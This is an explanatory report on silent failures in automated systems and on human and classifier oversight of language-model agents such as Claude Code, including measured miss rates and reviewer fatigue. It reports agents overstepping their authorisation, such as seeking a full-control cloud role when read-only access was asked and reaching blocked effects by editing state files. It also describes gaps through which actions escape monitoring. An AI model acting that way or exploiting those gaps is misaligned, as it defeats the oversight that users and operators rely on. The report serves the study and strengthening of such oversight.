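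The scheme relied on recipients to correct its errors, but the department's 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. Some letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. Other people did respond and confirmed that the yearly figure was right, without being warned that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

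#### Why complaints didn't stop it

Robodebt failed silently only at first. The department's computers reported no error, but by December 2016 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the main welfare organisation had explained the fault in a letter to the minister. The government kept using income averaging for almost three more years.

This was partly because recipients found it hard to complain effectively. The notices didn't explain how the system had calculated the debt. The first letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would respond online. Recipients had to account for earnings up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia noted the wide gap in resources and information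 between recipients and the government.

Some recipients won their appeals to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. Its members set aside several debts because an average couldn't prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those debts as the tribunal directed, but in effect treated each as a one-off error and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish its decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore.

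The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, could have examined the whole scheme. He opened an investigation in early 2017, but officials misled him about 2014 legal advice that had questioned averaging. In April 2017, he reported that the system's debts were accurate given the information available. Ministers then cited his report against other critics, so this failed review did more harm than having no review.

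Robodebt was not purely an unintended error. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department in 2015 while preparing the proposal for ministers, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four people it investigated. The software followed its rules throughout, and people decided to keep using it.

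Two court cases ended the averaging. In the first, the department recalculated the applicant's debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. But the case also led it to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who advised in September 2019 that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone that November, more than four years after the scheme began.

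In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court put the debts unlawfully asserted against about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures count debts that lacked a proper legal basis, including those of an unknown number of people who had in fact received too much. According to Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, the court approved A$475 million in further compensation, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share.

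### Processors that calculate wrongly

At Knight and in both government schemes, someone had a sign of the fault before the operator stopped it. Some faults in large computer fleets may give no sign at all. A defective processor can return a wrong result for a particular calculation without crashing or reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues at Facebook (now Meta) traced one case in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021). Files were going missing from a database after decompression. The program calculated each file's size before unpacking it, and one core (a processing unit within a processor) sometimes got the size wrong. The core returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53, which is 156, yet it calculated 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly. The program treated the affected files as empty and left them out.

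*Cores that don't count* (2021), by Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google, reported similar faults in a few cores per several thousand machines. One core encrypted data wrongly but made the matching error when decrypting it, so a test on that core alone would have recovered the original text and passed. Decrypting the same data elsewhere produced gibberish.

Both companies responded by testing machines that showed no sign of trouble. A test program gives the processor a calculation with a known answer and compares the result. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit et al., 2022) compares two ways of running these tests at Meta. Long tests during maintenance took about six months to cover the company's fleet. Very short tests that ran alongside normal work found about 70 per cent of the same faults within 15 days. The maintenance tests caught some faults that the short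 ones missed, so Meta kept both.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that tests of more than a million processors at Alibaba found about 3.6 defective ones in every 10,000. This figure is a minimum, because a test reveals a defect only if it includes a calculation that the processor gets wrong.

An operator can test an agent in the same way by occasionally giving it a case whose correct outcome is already known. This can reveal errors that nobody has complained about and the agent hasn't flagged. The test cases need to closely resemble the real work. Ordinary invoices wouldn't reveal a fault in how the agent handles foreign-currency invoices, just as test cases with steady incomes wouldn't have revealed the fault in Robodebt.

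### Speed, harm and the power to complain

The table compares the three cases with official records. The daily rates are averages over the whole period, calculated from the totals above.

| | Knight Capital | MiDAS (automatic findings) | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | More than 4 million trades in 45 minutes | About 50 wrong findings a day | About 270 people a day |
| **Time until the operator stopped it** | 45 minutes | 22 months | More than 4 years |
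| **Who bore most of the harm** | The operator | Benefit claimants | Benefit recipients |
| **How they could object** | By disconnecting the system | By appealing or suing | By supplying evidence, appealing or suing |

Faults lasted longest in the slowest systems. Speed made Knight's fault extremely expensive but also obvious, because a huge position appeared in the company's own account within minutes. In Michigan and Australia, each wrong decision looked like an ordinary case, and the people who first saw the damage had no control over the software.

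Knight also had the strongest reason to stop, since it was losing about $10 million a minute, whereas a wrong debt initially brought the Australian government money. Three cases are too few to establish that operators react faster when they bear the loss, and Knight's fault was also easier to see. But the pattern suggests that an operator that relies on its own accounts to reveal errors will be slow to discover the ones that favour it. For example, an invoicing agent that overcharges customers would make the company's revenue look better.

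Knight couldn't simply take back its trades and had to absorb the loss on the shares it had accumulated. The Australian government could refund what it had collected, but an error that lasts long enough may do permanent harm even if the money is returned in full. The refunds came only years later, and the 2026 judgment refers to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt.

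Language-model agents can fail in the same way as these earlier systems, through a systematic fault that ordinary monitoring doesn't report. The same remedies apply. Operators can compare an agent's inputs with its outputs, as they can with a router's. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for identifying tribunal decisions that raise wider legal questions and bringing them to senior officials. A company could similarly group complaints about its agent by cause, so that ten similar complaints lead to a search for a fault instead of ten separate refunds.

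The comparison is weaker for finding everyone affected. Robodebt was a set of fixed rules. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission as calling them "extremely rigid". Once the courts had rejected averaging, the government could identify the debts that depended on it. A language model's mistakes may depend on how a customer phrased a request, and a second run on the same case may give a different result. Its errors are then closer to those of a defective processor, which fails on some inputs and not on others for no reason an outsider can see. A company may repair such an agent without ever being sure which past decisions were wrong.

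Robodebt's notices gave no explanation, which made some recipients suspicious. Unlike Robodebt or MiDAS, an agent asked to justify a wrong debt can write a clear, polite explanation tailored to the person's circumstances. If the same agent makes the decisions and answers complaints, it may persuade the people whose objections would otherwise have exposed the fault.

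## Do people catch errors when they approve each action?

The Michigan figures couldn't show how many false accusations the agency's staff stopped. Measuring a catch rate requires giving reviewers known errors and counting how many they reject. In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of such a test for Claude Code, its agent for programmers. The reviewers rejected only about one dangerous command in seven.

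### Why a high approval rate proves little

In manual mode, Claude Code shows the user a permission prompt before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 per cent. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign of approval fatigue, but it also says that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

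Careful and careless reviewers can have the same approval rate. Suppose 3 commands in every 100 are harmful. A reviewer who reads every command and makes no mistakes approves the other 97. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects three commands at random also approves 97, but on average stops only 3 per cent of the harmful ones.

Claude Code can also show the user a plan before it begins a task, and users reject 39 per cent of plans, so they don't approve everything they are shown. But a user may reject a plan without having found an error, because she prefers another approach or realises on reading it that she asked for the wrong thing. A plan also describes a whole piece of work, whereas a permission prompt may show a single line of code and be the fortieth that day. Anthropic's figures don't separate these explanations.

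Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. Many of these rules cover an interpreter such as Python. Because a Python script can do almost anything a direct command can, such a rule approves nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether, so users have no chance to reject a command before it runs.

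### A test with 1,053 dangerous commands

For the experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran in either case.

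The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a language model that judges actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers rejected.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 |
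| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers and the classifier missed some of the same commands. The testers rejected 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. A person who saw only a handful of doubtful commands might pay more attention than these testers did, but the experiment didn't test this.

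The testers' catch rate also fell during the session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline fits approval fatigue, but testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who reached the fiftieth may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether the study ruled this out by placing the dangerous prompt at a random position and having every tester work through the same number of prompts.

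Fatigue within a session can't be the main problem in any case. Even early on, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

### How far the result carries over

Anthropic sells Claude Code, paid for the study and published it to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The study's figures would be more convincing if an outside group replicated them.

The setting could have biased the result in either direction. Destroying a database would have had no consequences for the testers, so they may have clicked faster than they would at work. But people tend to be more careful when they know somebody is evaluating them.

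Most silent failures are plausible mistakes, which are harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. An invoice with an outdated tax rate looks like any other invoice. A reviewer who skims will miss both kinds of error, while one who reads closely will probably notice a command that deletes a database but may still miss the tax rate. This suggests that catch rates for plausible mistakes could be even lower than 13.6 per cent. However, the prompts interrupted testers who were trying to finish a coding task. A bookkeeper whose whole job is to check invoices might do much better.

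Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether every tester had a small chance of catching it or whether a few careful testers would have caught nearly all such commands. If a company relies on one reviewer, in the first case she approves a repeated fault about six times on average before stopping it. In the second, she either stops it almost at once or never does.

A comparison of catch rates also leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would catch every dangerous one but be useless. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier rejected in this experiment. It reported in its earlier article that the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' ordinary work.

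Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a language model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. These sessions are closer to normal use than the experiment, but users weren't assigned to a mode, and the two groups may have worked on different tasks. The flagging could also make the classifier's rate look lower, because a blocked command might itself get a session flagged, adding sessions to the classifier's group in which nothing bad happened.

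### How the classifier reviews an action

Anthropic calls the arrangement with the classifier "auto mode". It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. The earlier article describes how it sorted actions at the time:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead without review, and so do those that the user's narrower rules allow.
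2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect them later with version control, software that keeps a record of changes.
3. Everything else, including commands and requests to websites, goes to the classifier. A quick check either allows the action or flags it. A slower check then reasons about the flagged actions and decides.

Anthropic tested both checks on harmless everyday actions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick check alone blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the harmful ones. Adding the slower check cut the false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent. A company that wants fewer interruptions has to accept more misses, whether the reviewer is a person or a program.

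The classifier receives what the user wrote and what the agent is about to do, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that the agent couldn't use them to get a bad action approved. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the t tools' results, the classifier did worse on the test cases. Advani's judges had a related weakness, since they rated a run as more complete when the agent claimed success.

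A blocked agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

However, this kind of check wouldn't stop the faulty invoices. The classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user authorised. If the user has told the agent to send invoices, sending one with the wrong tax rate is still authorised.

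### Why the reported miss rate ranges from 11 to 81 per cent

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out that a classifier that catches 89 per cent of dangerous commands still lets 11 per cent through. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) nevertheless agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that can do harm. That protects against accidents no matter who reviews the commands, but it also limits what the agent can do.

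The miss rate is much higher in other tests.

| Cases | Share the classifier missed |
|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands in the 2026 experiment | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Actions in ambiguous tasks, counting only those the classifier saw | 70% |
| All actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The last two rows come from an independent test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests like those made by people who maintain software systems. Each request had a clear purpose but left open how much the agent could change or how risky the change was. The researchers compared auto mode's decision on each of 253 actions with a reference answer about whether the user had authorised it.

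One reason for the high rate is that 36.8 per cent of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. In tasks about cleaning up old files, auto mode missed 92.9 per cent of the unauthorised actions.

The classifier also did badly on the actions it did see, because these tasks tested its main weakness, which is judging what the user has agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined among the 52 real cases, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. There is no such doubt when a command is plainly destructive and nobody asked for it, which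 may be why the miss rate in the 2026 experiment was so much lower.

Ji and colleagues say that their 81 per cent reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent. Neither figure is a general miss rate. Anthropic's comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic collected those cases from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. Ji and colleagues chose difficult requests and published their results in April, before Anthropic described later improvements to the classifier. On these requests, the classifier also blocked 31.9 per cent of the authorised actions it checked, so making it stricter would have caused more false alarms.

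The ambiguous requests are closer to unintended errors than the planted commands are. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to cancel it. If that job had belonged to a colleague, the cancellation would have succeeded without any error message. Nobody tested people on these ambiguous tasks, so the 81 per cent doesn't show that manual approval would have worked better. A user who knows the name of her own job has information that the classifier lacks, but it helps only if she reads the approval prompt.

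### A model of a tiring reviewer

If a reviewer's attention runs out, showing them more actions could make the system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation in which a program called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run without review, and the rest go to a person. A dangerous action can get through because the guard scored it too low or because the reviewer was too tired to notice it.

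The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on *ℓ*, the number of reviews so far, and on a capacity *C*:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews. Her catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the sixty-fifth, where it stays.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents and varied the threshold. The table compares the safest setting with sending every action to the reviewer.

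| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, reviewing every action lets more danger through than reviewing about two thirds of them. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve and didn't measure it on people. The paper describes the result as a direct consequence of that assumption and calls for a study that fits the curve to real reviewers.

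Anthropic's experiment supports the idea that catch rates fall, but not the numbers in Turan's formula. The formula starts the reviewer at a catch rate of 100 per cent, while the testers started at about 17 per cent. It also has no term for rest, so the catch rate it predicts never recovers, even after a break or a night off.

Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, whereas most permission prompts in ordinary use are probably harmless. The best share of actions to review could be very different when only one in 1,000 is dangerous.

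The labels that mark actions as safe or unsafe are also open to dispute. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The most relaxed reviewer labelled 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one labelled only 45 safe. Their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for people, but if real reviewers disagree as much, a catch rate will depend on whose judgement counts as correct.

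Reviewing fewer actions improves safety only if the guard is good at picking out the harmless ones. A rough calculation with Anthropic's figures illustrates this. Suppose a session has 100 prompts, one of them dangerous, and the reviewer has a 17 per cent chance of catching it if it is among the first 50 she reviews and a 5 per cent chance if it comes later. If she reviews all 100, she has an 11 per cent chance of stopping it. If a guard removes 50 harmless prompts, her chance rises to 17 per cent. If the guard removes 50 at random, it removes the dangerous one half the time, and her chance falls to 8.5 per cent. The guard helps only if it removes the dangerous prompt less than about 35 per cent of the time.

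Catch rates of 11 and 17 per cent are both poor, though. Finding out why a rested reviewer misses so many errors would achieve more than sorting the prompts better.

### Oversight requirements in law

Governments often require a person to approve automated decisions, assuming that person will catch errors. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Green found that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them.

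Green's second objection is that such a policy can encourage an agency to adopt a faulty system. The agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard, then blame the reviewer instead of the system when something goes wrong. Ministers used the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt in a similar way, citing it to defend the debts.

Green's review covers evidence about officials, such as judges and social workers, who receive a prediction or recommendation from an algorithm. They decide about one person at a time and often know things the algorithm doesn't. A programmer who approves a file operation has a different task, so this evidence doesn't directly indicate how often she would catch errors. But Green's main recommendation applies to both cases. Before an agency adopts a system, it should have to present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and the public should be able to review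 that evidence.

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee a system that the Act classes as high-risk must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe this last requirement as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight.

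A reviewer who knows that people tend to approve too much may still approve the next prompt without reading it. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or require reviewers to be tested. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, it also requires two people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it.

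The article doesn't apply yet. Under the amended *Article 113*, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their area of use. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these areas and gives the original date as 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The recitals of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, mention delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. An agent that sends ordinary invoices probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so its operator would have to decide for itself whether its reviewers are good enough.

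### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An operator can add known errors to the stream of requests and count how many its reviewers catch, much as Anthropic did with the testers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends this. Wu's sabotage validation tests automatic checks in the same way. As in Anthropic's experiment, a planted error must have no effect if the reviewer approves it.

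Suppose the invoicing company plants 20 wrong invoices among the 1,000 that a team reviews in a day, and the team catches 17. The measured catch rate is 85 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 95 per cent. Detecting fatigue requires more planted errors. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17 to 5 per cent, as in Anthropic's experiment, the company would need to plant about 100 errors early in the sessions and another 100 late. It would have to collect results over several weeks or combine those of several reviewers.

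Planted errors should vary in type, because an average catch rate can hide a type that reviewers usually miss. Even then, the method covers only errors that somebody has thought of planting. It may also change the catch rate it measures, since a reviewer who knows that some invoices are deliberately wrong may look harder at all of them. That is a benefit while the testing continues, but her catch rate may fall once it stops.

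Reid and colleagues suggest another test using real past cases. Reviewers produce reference answers by judging the cases with as much time and information as they need. The operator then compares those answers with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. A large gap means the problem is the workload, not a lack of knowledge.

The results can help the operator set a limit on how much each reviewer handles. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each level of risk and monitoring queue length, approvals per hour, time per case and the share of planted errors caught. If the load exceeds the limit, the operator should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Without a limit, reviewers are likely to absorb the extra work by reading less. One person who approves 1,000 invoices in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, compared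 with the two minutes assumed in the earlier calculation.

They also recommend leaving some decisions entirely to people, because reviewers who only approve an agent's work can gradually lose the skills they need to judge it.

### Approving rare and serious actions

Human approval works worst when prompts are frequent and mostly harmless. The case for it is stronger when an action is rare and its consequences are grave. A person who approves five actions a week can spend 20 minutes on each, and preventing a single disaster can justify years of reviews. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and wrote in an earlier article that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of such changes. Reid and colleagues also keep human review for actions that are high-impact or irreversible.

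Asking for approval less often won't by itself produce a good catch rate, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The reviewer also needs to understand what she is approving. She has little to judge if the request shows only a deletion command. If it also shows how many customer records the command will delete, a sample of them and whether a backup exists, she can notice that it will delete 214 records when she expected 12. The system should take these details from the database, not from the agent's account, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will also describe it wrongly. No experiment described here measures how much such details improve the catch rate, but an operator could measure this by planting errors.

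The reviewer's decision must also have an effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action. Reid and colleagues would let reviewers pause the whole workflow as well as refuse a single action. The tribunal members who set aside individual Robodebt debts could not pause the whole scheme.

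Sometimes one approval can cover many actions. For instance, before the agent sends 1,000 invoices, a bookkeeper could check the tax rates and rules it will use. She can then give one decision her full attention instead of hurrying through 1,000, and an outdated rate is easier to spot in a short list than on an invoice. She would still miss an error that occurs only when the agent applies the rules, such as reading a customer's country from the wrong field.

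## What does stopping at novel situations achieve?

An agent may apply a rule correctly for months and then read the wrong field when an address arrives in a format it hasn't handled before. A novel-situation trigger stops the agent at such a case and sends the case to a reviewer, who can ignore the thousands of ordinary ones. This works only if the errors are in the unfamiliar cases and software can detect those cases.

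### What each kind of trigger can detect

Novelty is only one possible reason to stop an agent. The table compares five kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Fires when | Errors it can catch | Errors it can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | An action is of a listed type or exceeds a limit | A single large or irreversible mistake | Many small mistakes below the limit |
| Unusual volume | The number or total value of actions leaves its normal range | Duplicated orders, endless loops | Wrong actions that take the place of right ones |
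| Low confidence | The model's confidence falls below a threshold | Mistakes in cases the model rates as doubtful | Confident mistakes |
| Unfamiliar input | An input is unlike past inputs | Mistakes on new formats, products or requests | Mistakes on familiar-looking inputs |
| The agent's own question | The agent concludes that it lacks information | Gaps that the agent notices | Gaps that the agent fills with an assumption |

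Fixed rules are the easiest to test. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud service, recommends writing them as ordinary code. A language model that rates an action's risk instead may read the same misleading text as the agent and reach the same wrong conclusion. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* bases the rules on an action's impact and whether anyone can reverse it.

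A rule that stops only irreversible actions may interrupt an agent very rarely. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a language model classified nearly a million actions by customers' agents and rated only 0.8 per cent as irreversible. But sending an invoice is irreversible, so under the same rule a person would have to approve every invoice an invoicing agent sends. Stopping only invoices above a set amount would interrupt the agent less often, but it wouldn't catch 300 invoices that are each $12 too high.

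A volume trigger works best against sudden changes. Suppose an agent approves an average of 40 refunds a day, with random variation, and stops if it reaches 60. A loop that issues hundreds of refunds will trigger the stop within the day. A fault that adds 10 wrong refunds a day raises the average to 50, and the count will reach 60 on only about one day in eleven. If the agent refunds the wrong customers but the number stays at 40, the trigger won't detect the error.

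AWS suggests combining fixed rules with live signals, such as the frequency of requests, the time of day and recent anomalies. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, uses an automatic reviewer as a selective check. The company reports that the reviewer blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and that about 7 per cent of chats that use it are interrupted at least once. These figures don't show how many harmful actions went through.

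### How a novelty detector works

A novelty detector compares each new input with a collection of past ones. One common version works as follows:

1. The operator collects *n* past cases that people have checked and found to be ordinary.
2. A program gives each case a score for how unusual it is. For example, it can turn each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which similar inputs get similar numbers. The score is then the distance to the nearest example in a separate set of ordinary cases.
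3. When a new case arrives, the program scores it in the same way.
4. The program counts how many of the *n* past cases have a score at least as high and calculates

p = (1 + number of past scores at least as high)/(n + 1)

5. If *p* is at or below a threshold, such as 0.01, the agent stops.

Suppose four of 999 past cases score at least as high as the new one. Then *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.005, and the agent stops. If 30 past cases score at least as high, *p* is 0.031 and the agent continues. The lowest possible *p* is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of past cases, so a detector with fewer than 99 past cases could never reach a threshold of 0.01.

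Statisticians call this number a conformal p-value. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied its use for finding outliers. Its main advantage is that it limits false alarms however the scores are distributed. An ordinary case has at most a 1 per cent chance of getting a *p* of 0.01 or less, as *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) explains.

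This holds if the new ordinary case and the past ones are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has a 1 per cent chance of being in the top ten, where the agent stops.

Ordinary work often changes over time, and then the cases are no longer exchangeable. If the past cases come from the spring and customers place more gift orders in December, the detector may raise many false alarms.

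Even with exchangeable cases, the 1 per cent false-alarm rate is an average over all the collections of past cases the operator might have drawn. For one particular collection of 999, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.7 per cent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the p-values depend on one another because they all use the same past cases. An unlucky collection therefore produces too many alarms every day until somebody replaces it.

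The p-value guarantees nothing about the catch rate, the share of novel cases that trigger an alarm. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) allows the outliers to come from any distribution, including one where novel cases score just like ordinary ones. A detector that gave every case a random score would still meet the limit on false alarms, but it would stop the agent for only 1 per cent of novel cases, the same rate as for ordinary ones.

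### From alarms to prevented errors

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day, 20 of which are novel, and a detector flags 80 per cent of the novel tasks and 1 per cent of the ordinary ones. Each day it would flag 16 novel tasks and about 100 ordinary ones, so a reviewer would have to look at about 116 tasks, of which roughly one in seven is novel.

At two minutes each, reviews of the 116 flagged tasks take just under four hours. A daily random sample of the same size would include a novel task only about once every four days, so the detector makes the search far more efficient. But six out of seven alarms are false, which encourages approval fatigue. Even a true alarm shows only that the task is novel, and the agent may have handled it correctly.

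Suppose the agent gets every case of one novel kind wrong. If the detector has an independent 80 per cent chance of catching each case, an average of 0.25 cases get past it before the first alarm, by the same formula as for a reviewer, (1 − d)/d. But a detector could also catch 80 per cent of novel cases overall by always catching four equally common kinds and always missing a fifth. If the agent's errors are of the fifth kind, the detector never raises an alarm.

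The reviewer can also miss the error after the alarm. If she recognises 90 per cent of the wrong actions she sees, the combined catch rate is 72 per cent, and an average of 0.39 wrong actions get through. If she recognises 13.6 per cent, the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment on dangerous commands, the combined rate is about 11 per cent and an average of about eight get through.

### Would a detector have stopped the drinks orders?

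In the drinks case, the unfamiliar holiday labels were the kind of input a novelty detector is meant to catch, but its success would have depended on which data it examined. If the system identified drinks from camera images, a detector that compared each image with past labels would probably have raised an alarm at one of the first cans. A detector that examined only production orders might have found nothing unusual, since a large order before the holidays is normal.

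The figure of 0.25 missed cases doesn't apply here, because cans with the same label get nearly the same score. The detector would either flag them almost at once or miss them all. If it flagged them, it could raise thousands of alarms for one cause, so the software should group the alarms into a single request. That request should also include the production orders that depend on the unrecognised cans, because a reviewer told only that a label is new may recognise it as a holiday label and dismiss the alarm.

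The detector could also stop flagging the new labels. Suppose it keeps the latest 999 images as its past cases and adds new ones without review. Once ten holiday cans with equally high scores are in the collection, *p* for the next one is at least 11/1,000, just above the threshold, so the alarms stop. Only reviewed cases should therefore enter the collection.

The company might have prevented the surplus more simply with a fixed rule that stopped production orders whenever a camera recorded a label that wasn't on an approved list. But someone would have had to foresee that a new label could affect the orders. A novelty detector doesn't require that foresight, although someone still has to choose what it measures. A volume trigger that compared total production with the previous year's holiday sales could have been a second safeguard. It would have reacted only after some surplus had built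 up, but probably well before hundreds of thousands of units.

### How well detectors recognise unfamiliar tasks

The catch rate of 80 per cent with 1 per cent false alarms is an assumption, and detectors have often done worse in tests on agents. *GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on agents that operate phones, computers and web browsers by reading the screen. The researchers set each detector to let 95 per cent of familiar tasks pass, then counted how many unfamiliar tasks, such as requests for functions or apps that didn't exist on the device, also passed.

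The best of five existing methods used embeddings and missed 32 to 49 per cent of the novel tasks, depending on the type of device. In the example with 10,000 tasks a day, such a detector would raise about 500 false alarms and catch 10 to 14 of the 20 novel tasks. Methods based on the model's uncertainty about its output missed at least 85 per cent.

Wu and colleagues also built their own detector, which measures how far an input lies from the centre of the agent's training data and learns which distances are typical. It classified every case correctly on five of the eight datasets. With some other models, its accuracy on smartphone tasks was only about 30 per cent. The perfect scores may also reflect obvious differences between the familiar and unfamiliar tasks in a benchmark, and a new kind of invoice might not differ so obviously from the old ones.

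The study also found that agents tended to succeed more often on inputs farther from the centre of the data. An unusual input isn't necessarily difficult, so reviewing the most unusual cases may not prevent the most errors.

Other detectors examine the agent's plan. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes a small neural network trained to flag plans that don't fit the task or whose steps don't fit together. It takes 32 milliseconds per check, so it can run before every task. On test sets with equal numbers of normal and faulty plans, it reached an F1 score of 0.88 to 0.94, compared with at most 0.69 for standard methods. The F1 score combines the share of faulty plans caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.

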